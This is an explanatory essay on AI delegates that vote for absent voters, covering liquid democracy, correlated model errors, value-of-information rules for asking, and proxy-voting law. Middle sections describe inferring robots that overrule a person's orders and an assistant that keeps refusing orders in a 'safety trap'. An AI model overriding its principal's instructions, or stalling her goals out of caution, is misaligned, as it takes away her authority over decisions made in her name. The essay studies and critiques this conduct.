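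Smarter delegation rules do not fully solve this. Kahng and colleagues considered two modest requirements. A rule should sometimes make the correct decision noticeably more likely than direct voting does, and any harm it does should shrink to nothing as the electorate grows. They proved that no local rule, under which each voter decides by looking only at the people she knows, meets both. If a local rule ever helps, there must be some situation in which a voter following it delegates. One can then build a large electorate in which many voters are in that situation and have the same few experts to delegate to. When those experts are all wrong, the group is wrong, although direct voting would almost certainly have been right.

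A central authority can avoid this problem by capping how many votes anyone may collect. Kahng and colleagues proved that the cap gives both properties if it grows slowly enough with the electorate and no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong.

Their theorem is about the worst case. In *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021) replied with models in which anyone may delegate to anyone else, with some randomness. In one, less competent voters are more likely to delegate but pick someone at random. In another, everyone is equally likely to delegate and tends to favour competent people. In these two models, the maximum number of votes one person holds grows only logarithmically with the size of the electorate, and liquid democracy satisfies probabilistic versions of both properties. However, *Toward Web 4.0* cites experiments by Campbell and colleagues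 in which participants delegated two to three times as often as the theory predicted, and did worse than if everyone had voted.

Small changes to the system can also keep votes from concentrating in a few delegates. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) analyses a model in which delegates who already have many votes tend to attract more. When each person names one delegate, the largest number of votes held by one delegate grows as a power of the number of participants. When each person names two and the system chooses between them, that maximum barely grows, increasing as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of participants.

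Letting people suspend a delegation and vote themselves also helps, if they do it. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) calculates how many votes a delegate should expect from a chain of people who each leave their delegation in place with probability p. A chain of any length adds at most p/(1 − p) expected votes. At p = 0.5, a chain of ten people adds just under one expected vote instead of ten. At p = 0.95, it adds about 7.6. Habermolt has had difficulty getting users to come back and check on their agents, which suggests that the higher figure is more realistic for AI delegates.

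### One agent for each absent voter

Giving every voter a separate agent prevents votes from piling up with one delegate. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement in simulated committees. Each agent votes only on behalf of its own principal, only when that principal is absent, and cannot pass the vote on.

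In perpetual voting, the same group makes a long series of decisions, and the voting rule gives more weight to people who have lost often. If the rule treats an absent voter as approving nothing, it counts her as dissatisfied with every decision she misses, and some rules then give her too much influence when she returns.

In the standard simulation, 20 voters chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Fourteen voters belonged to a majority group and six to a minority. Every option had scores on five features, such as cost or feasibility. Each voter gave the features personal weights and approved the options whose weighted score, plus a little random noise, passed a threshold. The agent used a form of logistic regression to estimate its principal's weights and threshold from the options the principal had approved before. It then approved every option whose estimated score passed the estimated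 threshold.

Shah and colleagues ran this 100 times under four voting rules. They measured how long voters went without a decision they approved of, how unequal people's influence was, and whether groups got their proportional share. Absence generally made the results less fair. When agents voted for the absent people, the results were mostly not significantly different from those with everyone present, although two of the rules did slightly worse on proportional shares. The benefit held until people missed more than about half of the rounds, which left the agents too few past votes to learn from.

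This is encouraging, but the test favoured the agents. The simulated voters chose by the same kind of formula that the agents were fitting, and their preferences never changed. Absence was about as common in the majority as in the minority. The check on outcomes was also lenient, because it counted a decision as preserved if it matched either the full-turnout result or the result without the absent voters. The study does show that an agent can repair a voting rule that absence has distorted, provided it learns from its own principal's record and that record is informative.

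The theorem by Kahng and colleagues no longer applies directly when agents are separate, because no voter holds anyone else's vote. Also, in their model one option is right for everybody, whereas a personal agent is right when it votes as its own principal would, so two agents can vote in opposite ways and both be correct. Concentration can still be a danger in two ways. *Toward Web 4.0* warns that if people may delegate to any AI agent, one capable agent could collect a great many votes. And when separate agents share a model and its mistakes, counting their votes separately overstates how much independent judgment went into the result.

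### Errors that agents share

*Odds Law* (2026) quantifies that overstatement. If every pair of n voters has correlation γ, their combined vote share is only as stable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/γ. Even with correlated votes, a large majority still converges on the truth, though more slowly, if the shared influences never push the voters below even odds of being right. A permanent error remains if some circumstance makes most of them wrong together.

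Language models do share errors to this extent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured the error correlation between pairs of open-weight models from different families and calculated its effect on a committee of unlimited size. If each agent is right 80 percent of the time, the committee would still be wrong about 4 to 18 percent of the time, which is 21 to 90 percent of a single agent's error rate. With independent agents, the committee's error rate would be almost zero. Agents that run on the same model would probably be at least as correlated as these pairs.

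Delegating to people who are more accurate on average can make a group's decisions worse if those people tend to be wrong at the same time. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, study voters who choose their delegates before a public event, such as the release of an audit, that helps some people and misleads others. Suppose the audit is equally likely to be sound or misleading. Ordinary voters are right 60 percent of the time either way, while a large group of specialists is always right if the audit is sound but right only 30 percent of the time if it is misleading. The specialists average 65 percent, but their majority would be wrong whenever the audit was misleading, which is half the time, whereas a large electorate of ordinary voters would almost always decide correctly. Spreading the delegated votes evenly among thousands of specialists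 would not fix this. Gilbert and colleagues propose a cautious rule under which people delegate only to those who are more competent than they are in both situations.

In these models, only one option is correct, so every mistake favours the wrong one. Personal agents can make mistakes in either direction. An agent that misreads a supporter removes a yes vote, and one that misreads an opponent adds a yes vote. These mistakes partly cancel out, but a bias towards one option does not.

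### How a 52 percent majority can disappear

Suppose that 52 percent of a large electorate supports a measure and AI delegates cast all the votes. Let a be the share of supporters whom the agents misread as opponents, and b the share of opponents whom they misread as supporters. The support that the vote records is

0.52 × (1 − a) + 0.48 × b.

If the agents misread 25 percent of each side, they keep 39 points of genuine support and add 12 points of mistaken support. The total is 51 percent, so the measure still passes. Equal error rates on both sides move the result towards an even split, but they cannot reverse it unless the agents are wrong more than half the time.

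If the agents misread 30 percent of supporters and 20 percent of opponents, they record 36.4 points of real support and 9.6 points of mistaken support. The total is 46 percent, so the measure fails. The agents are right about 74.8 percent of the time, almost the same rate as before. Reversing the two error rates raises recorded support to 56 percent, and the measure passes comfortably, which also misrepresents the electorate.

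The imbalance can be much smaller than this. With error rates of 26 percent for supporters and 24 percent for opponents, recorded support is exactly 50 percent, so a two-point difference is enough to erase the majority. Nobody can tell from a match rate of 75 percent alone whether the agents would have got this vote right. A study would have to report the two error rates separately, and for a close vote it would need a very large sample to estimate them precisely enough.

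The effect of errors also depends on the number of voters. In a cooperative of 100 members with 52 in favour, independent errors of 25 percent on each side would let the motion pass only about 55 percent of the time. With a million voters and the same share in favour, those errors would almost never change the result. But a larger electorate also makes a bias toward one side more certain to decide a close vote, because there is less random variation to offset it.

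A lean may also change from one question to the next. Suppose the agents misread 30 percent of supporters and 20 percent of opponents on half of a year's motions, and the reverse on the other half. Over the year they misread 25 percent of each side, so an auditor who looked only at the yearly figures would conclude that they were even-handed. Yet on motions with 52 percent support, they would record 46 percent support in the first half and 56 percent in the second. Gilbert and colleagues describe the same averaging mistake. Model defaults are an obvious source of such leans, since a default can favour spending on one question and caution on another. Researchers can use simulated votes to measure the drift towards these defaults.

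If the organisers know both error rates, they can correct the total. They could estimate a and b by asking a random sample of principals to vote for themselves and comparing those votes with their delegates' votes. True support is then (recorded support − b) / (1 − a − b). For the failed measure, (0.46 − 0.20) / 0.50 recovers the 52 percent. But nobody would know which individual ballots were wrong, and the corrected figure would be a survey estimate rather than a count of votes, so people who accept being outvoted might not accept a defeat that depended on the correction.

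### Filling in a vote or abstaining

An agent that isn't sure can leave the ballot blank. When it votes for a single principal on a yes-or-no motion that needs a majority of the votes cast, a correct vote moves the margin one vote in her favour, a wrong vote moves it one vote against her, and abstaining leaves it unchanged. Filling in the vote therefore helps her on average whenever the agent is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

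If every agent follows this reasoning, the group can still get the wrong result. Suppose 520 of 1,000 voters are in favour, and many of the 1,000 don't vote themselves. The table shows the recorded support if their agents abstain, if the agents vote but misread 25 percent of each side, and if the agents vote but misread 30 percent of supporters and 20 percent of opponents.

| Who is absent | Agents abstain | Agents vote, even errors | Agents vote, uneven errors |
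|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of both sides | 52.0% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| 40% of supporters, 30% of opponents | 48.1% | 50.4% | 48.6% |

When supporters and opponents are absent equally often, abstaining gives the right result. Agents with uneven errors reverse it, even though each is more likely than not to vote as its principal would. When supporters are absent more often, abstaining gives the wrong result, and agents with even errors correct it. The case for filling in votes is therefore strongest when absence is uneven and the agents' errors are even. If the motion needs a majority of all members, abstaining itself biases the result strongly towards rejection. Only 312 of the 520 supporters would be recorded in either row, far short of the 501 needed.

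*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared filling in missing votes with abstaining on real ballots. It used language models to stand in for voters in three American presidential elections and in a 2023 vote on how to spend part of the city budget in Aarau, Switzerland. In the two-way American elections, the models' choices were 84.5 percent consistent with the voters' own. On the real Aarau ballots, where people chose among many projects, consistency was under 6 percent, on a measure that compares how two ballots order each pair of options. The models' choices were also less consistent than people's when the ballot format changed. An agent that does well on yes-or-no motions may therefore be nearly useless at filling in a long ballot. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the gap between simple and complex ballots is more informative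 than the exact figures.

The winning projects were far more stable than the individual ballots. Under two proportional voting rules, the outcomes with AI ballots were about 70 percent consistent with the human ones. One of these rules, equal shares, divides the budget equally among the voters and pays for each project from its supporters' shares. Majumdar and colleagues explain that cheap projects need little support under this rule, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. With 80 percent of the voters removed, 84 percent of the winning projects stayed the same. Much of this stability resembles that of a necessary winner, since the result hardly depends on the missing ballots, so it is weak evidence of how well the models predicted voters' preferences.

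Majumdar and colleagues studied abstention by removing the Aarau voters whose survey answers on digital skills, political engagement and trust suggested they were most likely to stay at home. Without these voters, some of the winning projects no longer won. Replacing the missing voters with AI stand-ins restored part of the original result, and worked better for these groups than for voters removed at random. This supports filling in missing votes when some groups are more likely to abstain than others. But everyone removed had actually voted, which let the researchers check the stand-ins. People who really do stay at home may be harder to predict.

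Majumdar and colleagues exclude voters who abstain on purpose, and say that AI representation may be unwanted for them. A member of the cooperative might stay away to deny the meeting a quorum, or because she is selling her flat and thinks the others should decide. Shah and colleagues point out that many people are absent for other reasons, such as illness, and that it is unfair to treat them as having agreed to whatever the rest decide. An agent that sees only an empty ballot cannot tell these cases apart. Its principal could tell it in advance whether her silence means that it should vote on her behalf or leave her out.

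## Models of when a delegate should obey, infer or ask

An agent that fills in a ballot for an absent member has to combine what she has said with what she has done. In decision theory, the agent treats her instruction as evidence of what she wants and weighs it against the other evidence. If the remaining doubt could lead to a serious enough mistake, the agent asks her. In game theory, the agent also has to consider that she may choose her words for their effect on it or on the people it deals with.

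### Instructions as evidence

Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the member would favour the cooperative's original motion, a rise of 15 euros a month to repair the roof. Her instruction to oppose any rise counts 6 to 1 against, meaning that members who oppose this repair are six times as likely to have given such an instruction as members who favour it. Her record of voting for maintenance counts 4 to 1 in favour. The agent multiplies these odds using Bayes' rule and gets 4 to 6, or a 40 percent chance that she would favour the repair. It therefore votes against the motion, with a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

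The instruction narrowly outweighs the voting record here. Without the record, the chance of error would be one in seven, and if the record had favored the repair by 7 to 1, the agent would have voted for it. An agent that always obeys behaves as if every instruction were overwhelming evidence. These odds are invented, and only experiments comparing people's instructions with their choices can show what realistic odds would be.

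Multiplying the odds also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the member's view of the repair, which can easily be false. Suppose the 4 to 1 came from two votes that the agent counted at 2 to 1 each. If both votes were about stages of the same lift repair, the second adds almost nothing, so the record counts for only 2 to 1 and the chance of error falls to 25 percent.

The instruction and the record may also be connected. If she wrote the instruction because she regretted those votes, they are weak evidence of what she wants now, and the agent should be more confident in voting no. But perhaps past repairs were paid for from the reserves, so she was thinking only of heating charges when she wrote it. In that case, the instruction might count only 2 to 1 against, the odds would become 4 to 2 in favour, and the agent should vote yes.

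*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) handles this dependence in principle by judging how likely each user message is given everything before it. In practice, the system uses a language model to propose several things the user might want and score how well each fits the whole conversation, so the accuracy of the resulting odds depends on the model's scoring.

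### When a question is worth asking

With a 40 percent chance of error, the obvious alternative is to ask. If the agent doesn't, the member's expected loss is the chance that it has misread her, times what she loses if the motion goes the wrong way, times the chance that her vote decides the result. If it does ask, and she answers correctly, she avoids that loss but pays the cost of the interruption. So the agent should ask when

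chance of error × loss × chance of being decisive > cost of asking.

Suppose the loss is 10 and the burden of asking is 1, in the same units. If her vote is certain to decide the motion, asking avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should ask. If her vote has a one in twenty chance of deciding it, asking avoids an expected loss of only 0.2, so the agent should not ask. The break-even point is a one in four chance. An agent that asked whenever it was less than 70 percent confident would ask in both cases.

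Her answer may also be wrong, perhaps because she misread the question on her phone. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, proves that such an agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds the cost of asking (as a fraction of the loss) plus the chance that the answer is wrong. For a decisive vote, this cost is 0.1, so the agent should still ask if one answer in ten is wrong, but not if one in three is. The proof assumes that mistaken answers are equally likely in either direction. A question such as "Do you accept a higher charge?" may well break that assumption by nudging people towards no.

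The general form of the rule is the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a procedure for language models. The agent estimates how good its best action would be now and how good it would be after each possible answer to a question. The question's net value is the average improvement minus the burden on the user. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops asking when no question has a positive net value.

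They compared this with asking a fixed number of questions, asking when the model was unsure, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The tasks included guessing animals, diagnosing diseases and choosing flights. The procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its advantage comes from considering the stakes. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so it justified more questions.

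A question has no value if every likely answer leaves the vote unchanged. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a test for agents on this principle, using a solver to calculate how much each missing fact could change the best decision. In the cooperative, the answer to "Did you mean repairs too?" could change the vote, but "Do you care about the building?" is nearly useless because members on both sides would say yes.

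The agent can also vote first and accept a correction later. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users easily correct an assistant after it had acted, their system often calculated that asking a question would add nothing. This approach suits a ballot that stays open for a week, because the agent can cast a provisional vote and notify the member. But it works only if she reads the message, and the users in these tests were language models that always replied. If only one question in five gets an answer in time and every question interrupts her, even asking about a decisive vote saves only 0.8, too little to justify the interruption.

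In household tasks, the same system satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The system also did better than asking every time. Ordinary reasoning models, which made no such calculation, asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer, so developers can't assume a delegate will consult its principal more as its reasoning improves.

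As the deadline for a vote approaches, the agent has a better idea whether the result will be close, but the member has less time to reply.

### What the rule for asking leaves out

The rule applies to one agent at a time, so it doesn't account for errors that many agents share. Suppose 30 of the cooperative's 100 members have told their agents to oppose any rise, and all 30 agents run on the same model. In the extreme case, there is a 40 percent chance that all 30 have misread their members in the same way and a 60 percent chance that all have read them correctly. Each vote alone has a one in twenty chance of deciding the motion, so each agent calculates a saving of 0.2 and doesn't ask.

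Together, though, the 30 votes might have an 80 percent chance of deciding it. The expected loss to these members is then 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 × 30 = 96, while asking them all would cost 30. Each agent's own question would achieve little, but the group would be much better off if they all asked. They might not all need to ask, since a few answers would reveal a mistake that all the agents had made. The platform is better placed than any single agent to notice this, and it could skip the questions when there is a necessary winner. A lean that no individual agent has reason to check can also erase a 52 percent majority.

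The rule also treats a wrong vote as harmless if it doesn't change the result, but the member may still mind. Her neighbours may see that she voted against the roof, and if the agent later treats that vote as part of her record, it will base its next prediction partly on its own mistake. She may also simply object to a false statement in her name. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of how AI agents should act for people, holds that a mandate is more than an inferred preference, and the same applies to a vote.

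One repair is to add a value for being represented correctly, r, which she loses whenever the agent gets her vote wrong. The agent should then ask when

chance of error × (loss × chance of being decisive + r) > cost of asking.

If the vote has a one in twenty chance of being decisive, the agent should ask her when r is above 2, which is a fifth of what she would lose if the motion went the wrong way. Some members would set r higher than 2, and others would set it at zero. The agent could ask her for r once, when she sets the agent up.

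### Obedient and inferring robots

If asking is too burdensome, the agent has to choose between obeying and inferring. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares the two mathematically. In its model, a person orders an action in every round, and a robot decides whether to carry it out. The person knows what she values but is "noisily rational", meaning that she is more likely to order better actions but sometimes orders a worse one. The robot tries to serve her values but can learn about them only from her orders. Each action has several features, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them.

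They prove that a robot with a correct model of the person, which always takes the action with the highest expected value, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. This is because obeying is always among the robot's options, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. The two robots do equally well throughout only if the person never gives a bad order. As the inferring robot learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best actions. Its advantage over the obedient robot eventually grows larger if the person makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to get there because her orders reveal less about her values.

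This proof depends heavily on the robot having the correct model. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a model that left out some of the features the person cared about. The robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. Suppose the member's agent considers the state of the building and the total cost of repairs, but has no way to represent how much cash she has each month. She loses her job and starts telling the agent to oppose small rises. Nothing in its model explains these instructions, so it treats them as mistakes and overrules her when she most needs it to obey.

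Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient than it should have been, because the robot had more ways to explain an odd order, but the robot still did better than one that obeyed every order. Misjudging how error-prone the person was didn't change the actions of a robot that used the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of values that best explains her orders. It could change the actions of the theoretically optimal robot, which also relies on prior beliefs about what people value.

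Milli and colleagues use this estimate to test whether a model has left something out. Almost any single order makes sense under some set of values, so a robot that has heard only one order should nearly always agree with it. Their robot obeys for the first ten rounds, and in each it checks whether the values it infers from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If it disagrees too often, it concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. This robot did better than the plain inferring robot when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

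A developer could require the same of an AI delegate before allowing it to depart from instructions. The delegate would then have reason to obey or ask when it couldn't explain an instruction. But a cooperative that votes four times a year would take two and a half years to provide ten rounds, and the member's circumstances could change in that time.

The person in those models also knows everything relevant to her choices. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models an assistant that has information the human lacks and can refuse an order to prevent harm. One result is a "safety trap", in which the assistant keeps avoiding harm but never achieves what the human wanted. For example, if an agent voted to postpone the roof repair until it was certain the member could afford it, it would protect her budget at every meeting while the roof got worse.

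None of these models assigns value to the person's authority itself. If a robot overrules her and picks a slightly better action, that counts as an improvement, even if she never gave it permission.

### How much principals choose to reveal

So far the member's evidence has been fixed. In practice she decides how much to tell her agent, and Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model that decision as a game between two people. Alice and Bob each have a preference on a numerical scale, θ, and each has an agent. Both agents start from the same prior, μ, which is the model's idea of what people in general want and plays the part of the model default. The more a person reveals, the more weight, λ, the agent gives to that person's own preference. On average, its estimate is

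λθ + (1 − λ)μ.

The group decision is the average of the two estimates. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, plus a penalty for revealing information. That penalty rises without limit as the person approaches full disclosure.

Suppose Alice's preference is 0.8, Bob's is 0.3 and the prior is 0.5. Alice has told her agent a lot, so her agent's weight is 0.6. Bob has said little, so his agent's weight is 0.2. Alice's agent estimates 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, and Bob's estimates 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46. The group decision is the average of the two estimates, 0.57, which is close to the full-information result of 0.55.

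Alice's agent estimates her preference 0.12 too low and Bob's estimates his 0.16 too high, but most of the error cancels in the decision because the two people are on opposite sides of the prior. If Bob's preference were 0.7 instead, with the same weight, his agent would estimate 0.54. The decision would then be 0.61, although the average of their preferences would be 0.75. The errors would add up because both agents would err downwards, towards the prior. This arrangement therefore represents people worst when they agree with one another but differ from the model default.

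Their choices about what to reveal make this worse. Alice's gain from revealing a little more is proportional to the distance between the group decision and her preference. She therefore reveals more when an opponent's disclosure pulls the decision away from her, and can reveal less when an ally's disclosure brings it closer. With her weight at 0.6 and Bob saying nothing, the decision is 0.59, which is 0.21 from her preference. If Bob prefers 0.3 and reveals enough to raise his weight to 0.2, the distance grows to 0.23. If he prefers 0.7, the same weight reduces the distance to 0.19.

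Chen and colleagues prove that this holds in equilibrium when both people reveal something. If two pairs are equally far from the prior, the pair with conflicting preferences reveals more than the pair that agrees. Nobody reveals everything, and people close enough to the prior reveal nothing. The person further from the prior, whom the default suits less, reveals at least as much as the other.

Some people benefit from the inaccuracy. If Bob's preference is 0.55 and he says nothing, while Alice's weight is still 0.6, the decision is 0.59. With full information it would be 0.675, much further from what he wants. The pair's combined loss from the decision itself is never lower with agents than when both participate directly, but they may still be better off overall if participating would take a lot of their time.

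The model covers only two people and a decision that is an average, so it doesn't directly describe a vote on a motion. But a similar calculation suggests a problem for larger groups. With 100 members, any extra weight Alice gains moves the average only a fiftieth as far as it does with two, while explaining herself takes her just as much effort. Many members would leave their agents close to the AI model's default opinion, which would then largely determine the group decision.

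### Instructions as commitments in bargaining

An instruction can also be useful because it misstates what the principal would accept. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer's agent may pay at most $16,000, and the directors who could raise the limit can't meet for months. If the seller knows all this and would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the seller has to accept that price, so the buyer gains from the limit.

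An agent that acts on inferred preferences would destroy this advantage. It would correctly infer that its principal would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house, and a seller who knew the agent reasoned this way would hold out for $19,000. Here the agent serves its principal better by obeying than by acting on an accurate prediction, so it should follow her instruction even though it knows she would pay more.

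The tactic works only if the other side can see the instruction and believes that nobody can change it in time. Many AI delegates are poorly suited to this. Habermolt's users, for example, can edit their agents' views at any moment, so a show of firmness would convince nobody. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* similarly derives the power to commit from the difficulty of backing down, and changing a line of text takes almost no effort. A developer could let users lock an instruction until a vote closes. But if the seller's agent had locked in a minimum of $19,000, there would be no sale, although both sides might have been happy with $18,000.

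Even without a commitment, an agent that infers its principal's limit has to keep that limit private. *Loyal Agents* (2026) gives the example of a seller who asks a buyer's agent how flexible the buyer is on price. A candid answer would weaken the buyer's bargaining position. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) instead proposes that one neutral model serve both sides. The model learns each side's interests in a short conversation and never bargains for either. Each side may still be tempted to exaggerate its interests to the model.

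When delegates decide by vote, the voting rule affects which misleading instruction is worth giving. Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, studies districts that choose representatives to negotiate over a public project and who pays for it. A representative known to be reluctant can demand a better deal in return for support. An enthusiastic one needs less compensation, so is more likely to join the majority coalition, which makes everyone outside it pay. Districts do better with reluctant representatives when a project needs nearly everyone's agreement, because there are few outsiders to exploit, and with enthusiastic ones when a small majority is enough.

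The member's order to oppose any rise might be a tactic of this kind, if the roof repair needs near-unanimous support and the board can offer discounts to win votes. The tactic is easier with an AI delegate, because the user only has to type an instruction, whereas voters have to find a suitably reluctant candidate. If every member gives such an order, the cooperative may reject repairs that would benefit nearly everyone. Harstad finds the same bias against worthwhile projects when the required majority is too large.

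### Exaggerated instructions

People may also mislead their own agents to get around the model's default behaviour. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives the example of a user who would rather have a funny email than a professional one, but whose agent's designer has discouraged humour. If the user states this preference accurately, the agent writes a professional email. The user can get a funny one by claiming to care about humour far more than they do.

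This can backfire when the agent knows of options that the user doesn't. Suppose the agent could also write an email that is fully professional and fairly funny, which the user would like most. A moderate request would have produced that email, but a user who thinks she must choose between the two qualities has no reason to make one. A cooperative member who suspects that her agent favours repairs might tell it never to accept a rise. If the city then offers to pay for the whole roof in exchange for a rise of one euro, the agent will vote against the offer even though it is a good deal for her.

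An agent that discounts strong language can make this worse. If it treats "never" as "preferably not", members who mean never have to find stronger words, and those who speak plainly lose influence. The 6 to 1 weight of an instruction therefore depends partly on how people expect the agent to interpret them.

Exaggerating can benefit a person even when their agent has no bias. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people whose learning software repeatedly plays a game for them. In one example, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls by one unit for every unit they produce in total. Each has a true production cost of 1/2 per unit. If both tell their software the truth, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm claims a cost of 3/8, its software produces more, the other firm's software learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit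 rises to 1/32.

The other firm has the same incentive. When both misreport as well as they can, each claims a cost of 2/5, produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50, which is less than if both had been honest. Each program does its best given the other's behaviour, without accounting for its own effect on that behaviour. The users account for this effect when they choose what to misreport. Kolumbus and Nisan found in related work that delegating to learning software can also reverse familiar results about auctions. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. When learning software bids repeatedly for them, they can gain by misstating that value to it.

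People usually have to give up more to mislead an agent through behaviour than through words. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models people who pretend to be less environmentally responsible than they are so that a regulator will offer them larger incentives. To keep up the pretence, they have to make choices they don't like. This is a reason to trust past choices more than instructions when people have something to gain by exaggerating. The reason is weaker for votes, because someone whose vote is unlikely to decide anything gives up almost nothing by voting insincerely.

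### What the revelation principle promises

The revelation principle, a well-known result in economics, states that if any set of rules produces some outcome in equilibrium, there is also a set of rules that produces the same outcome by asking people for their private information, with honesty as an equilibrium. The proof adds something very like an AI delegate. Each person tells it the truth, and it plays the strategy she would have played herself.

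Suppose each of the two firms' software is redesigned so that, when its owner reports the true cost of 1/2, it acts as if the cost were 2/5. The software now does the misreporting, and neither firm can gain by lying to it, but each still earns 1/50. The principle makes honesty possible without improving the outcome, and it doesn't imply that people are honest with agents that weren't designed to make honesty worthwhile. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), explaining that year's economics prize, describes such truth-telling systems as tools for analysis, not descriptions of real institutions.

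Clever design can't remove every reason to lie either. On a yes-or-no motion decided by majority, the member can't improve the result by voting against her own preference, so she has no reason to mislead an agent that votes exactly as she says. She might have a reason if there are three options for the roof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when a deterministic voting rule can elect any of three or more options, and voters may rank them in any order, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting unless one voter dictates the result. Bargaining has a similar limit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) explains that when a buyer and a seller each have a private valuation and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary system can keep both honest and complete every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

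The principle also assumes that people can report everything relevant. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) notes that it may fail when there are limits on the information a designer may collect. AI delegates face such a limit in practice, because a user who spends two minutes on setup can't describe her preferences on every motion the agent will vote on.

Finally, the designer must be able to promise how the system will use what people tell it. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) shows that the standard principle fails without that promise, because an honest report reveals what kind of person someone is, and the designer may later use this against them. Suppose the member tells her agent that she could afford 25 euros a month if she had to. If the board can read that, it may propose 25 euros next, and she would have been better off saying nothing.

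## How shareholder voting treats instructions and silence

American companies deal with sparse instructions at every annual meeting. Their shareholders elect directors, give an opinion on executive pay and approve mergers, but few attend. Most who vote use a proxy card or web form, and many shareholders send nothing. The rules for handling proxies and silence go back to the 1930s, and they seldom let anyone guess what a particular shareholder wants.

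### Marked, unmarked and missing cards

The card usually comes from the company's board. Rule 14a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, controls its form. According to the text on FindLaw, the card must state in bold type who is asking for the vote, list each matter separately and, on most matters, offer boxes to approve, disapprove or abstain.

Suppose a shareholder marks her proxy card against a merger and returns it. Whoever holds her proxy must vote her shares against the merger, even if they think that she misunderstood it or that it would make her richer.

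If a shareholder signs the proxy card but marks nothing, the proxy holder may vote her shares, as long as the company has printed on the card, in bold type, how it intends to vote them. A board normally prints that it will follow its own recommendations. Some companies let shareholders give all their votes for directors to one candidate, and SEC staff guidance reproduced in Deloitte's *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C* allows a company to do this even with the votes from unmarked cards, if it announces this in bold type and state law permits it.

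The company applies the same default to everyone rather than trying to predict what she would have chosen, and she can read that default before she signs. Few users of an AI delegate can read the model's default in advance.

Critics have objected to the rule because a shareholder who marks two items and skips a third may have meant to abstain on the third. The SEC's *Comments on Rulemaking Petition* collects letters on a request to stop companies from voting the items that shareholders leave blank, but the rule still lets companies do so.

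A card can't list questions that come up after the company prints it. Rule 14a-4 therefore lets the card give the proxy holder discretion over a few of them, such as whom to elect if a nominee can no longer serve. Horace Greeley's electors faced this problem in 1872, and a shareholder can deal with it in advance by signing the card. An AI delegate could similarly ask at setup what to do if the option its principal chose is no longer available.

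The holder may also get discretion over some proposals that other shareholders will raise at the meeting but the company has left off its card. According to the law firm Tucker Ellis, a proposal's sponsor can remove this discretion by soliciting enough shareholders to pass it. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), published in September, proposes to widen the company's discretion. Shareholders could opt out by ticking a box, so anyone who overlooked the box would give the company their vote. The SEC also considers alternatives, including reversing this default and providing a separate box for each proposal.

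If a shareholder holds shares in her own name and doesn't send in a vote, nobody votes them. In 1976, shareholders held about 71 percent of securities in their own names, according to a later SEC order. Most people now own shares through a broker, which appears in the company's records as the holder. The broker forwards the company's materials to the real owner, asks for instructions, and must follow them if they arrive in time.

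When owners don't reply, brokers follow Rule 452 of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which dates from 1937. According to Reinhart's *Broker Discretionary Voting in Director Elections Is Eliminated*, a broker that has no instructions by the tenth day before the meeting may vote as it likes on "routine" matters but may not vote on others. Mergers and contested questions are never routine, nor is anything that, in the words of another SEC document, "may affect substantially the rights or privileges" of the stock.

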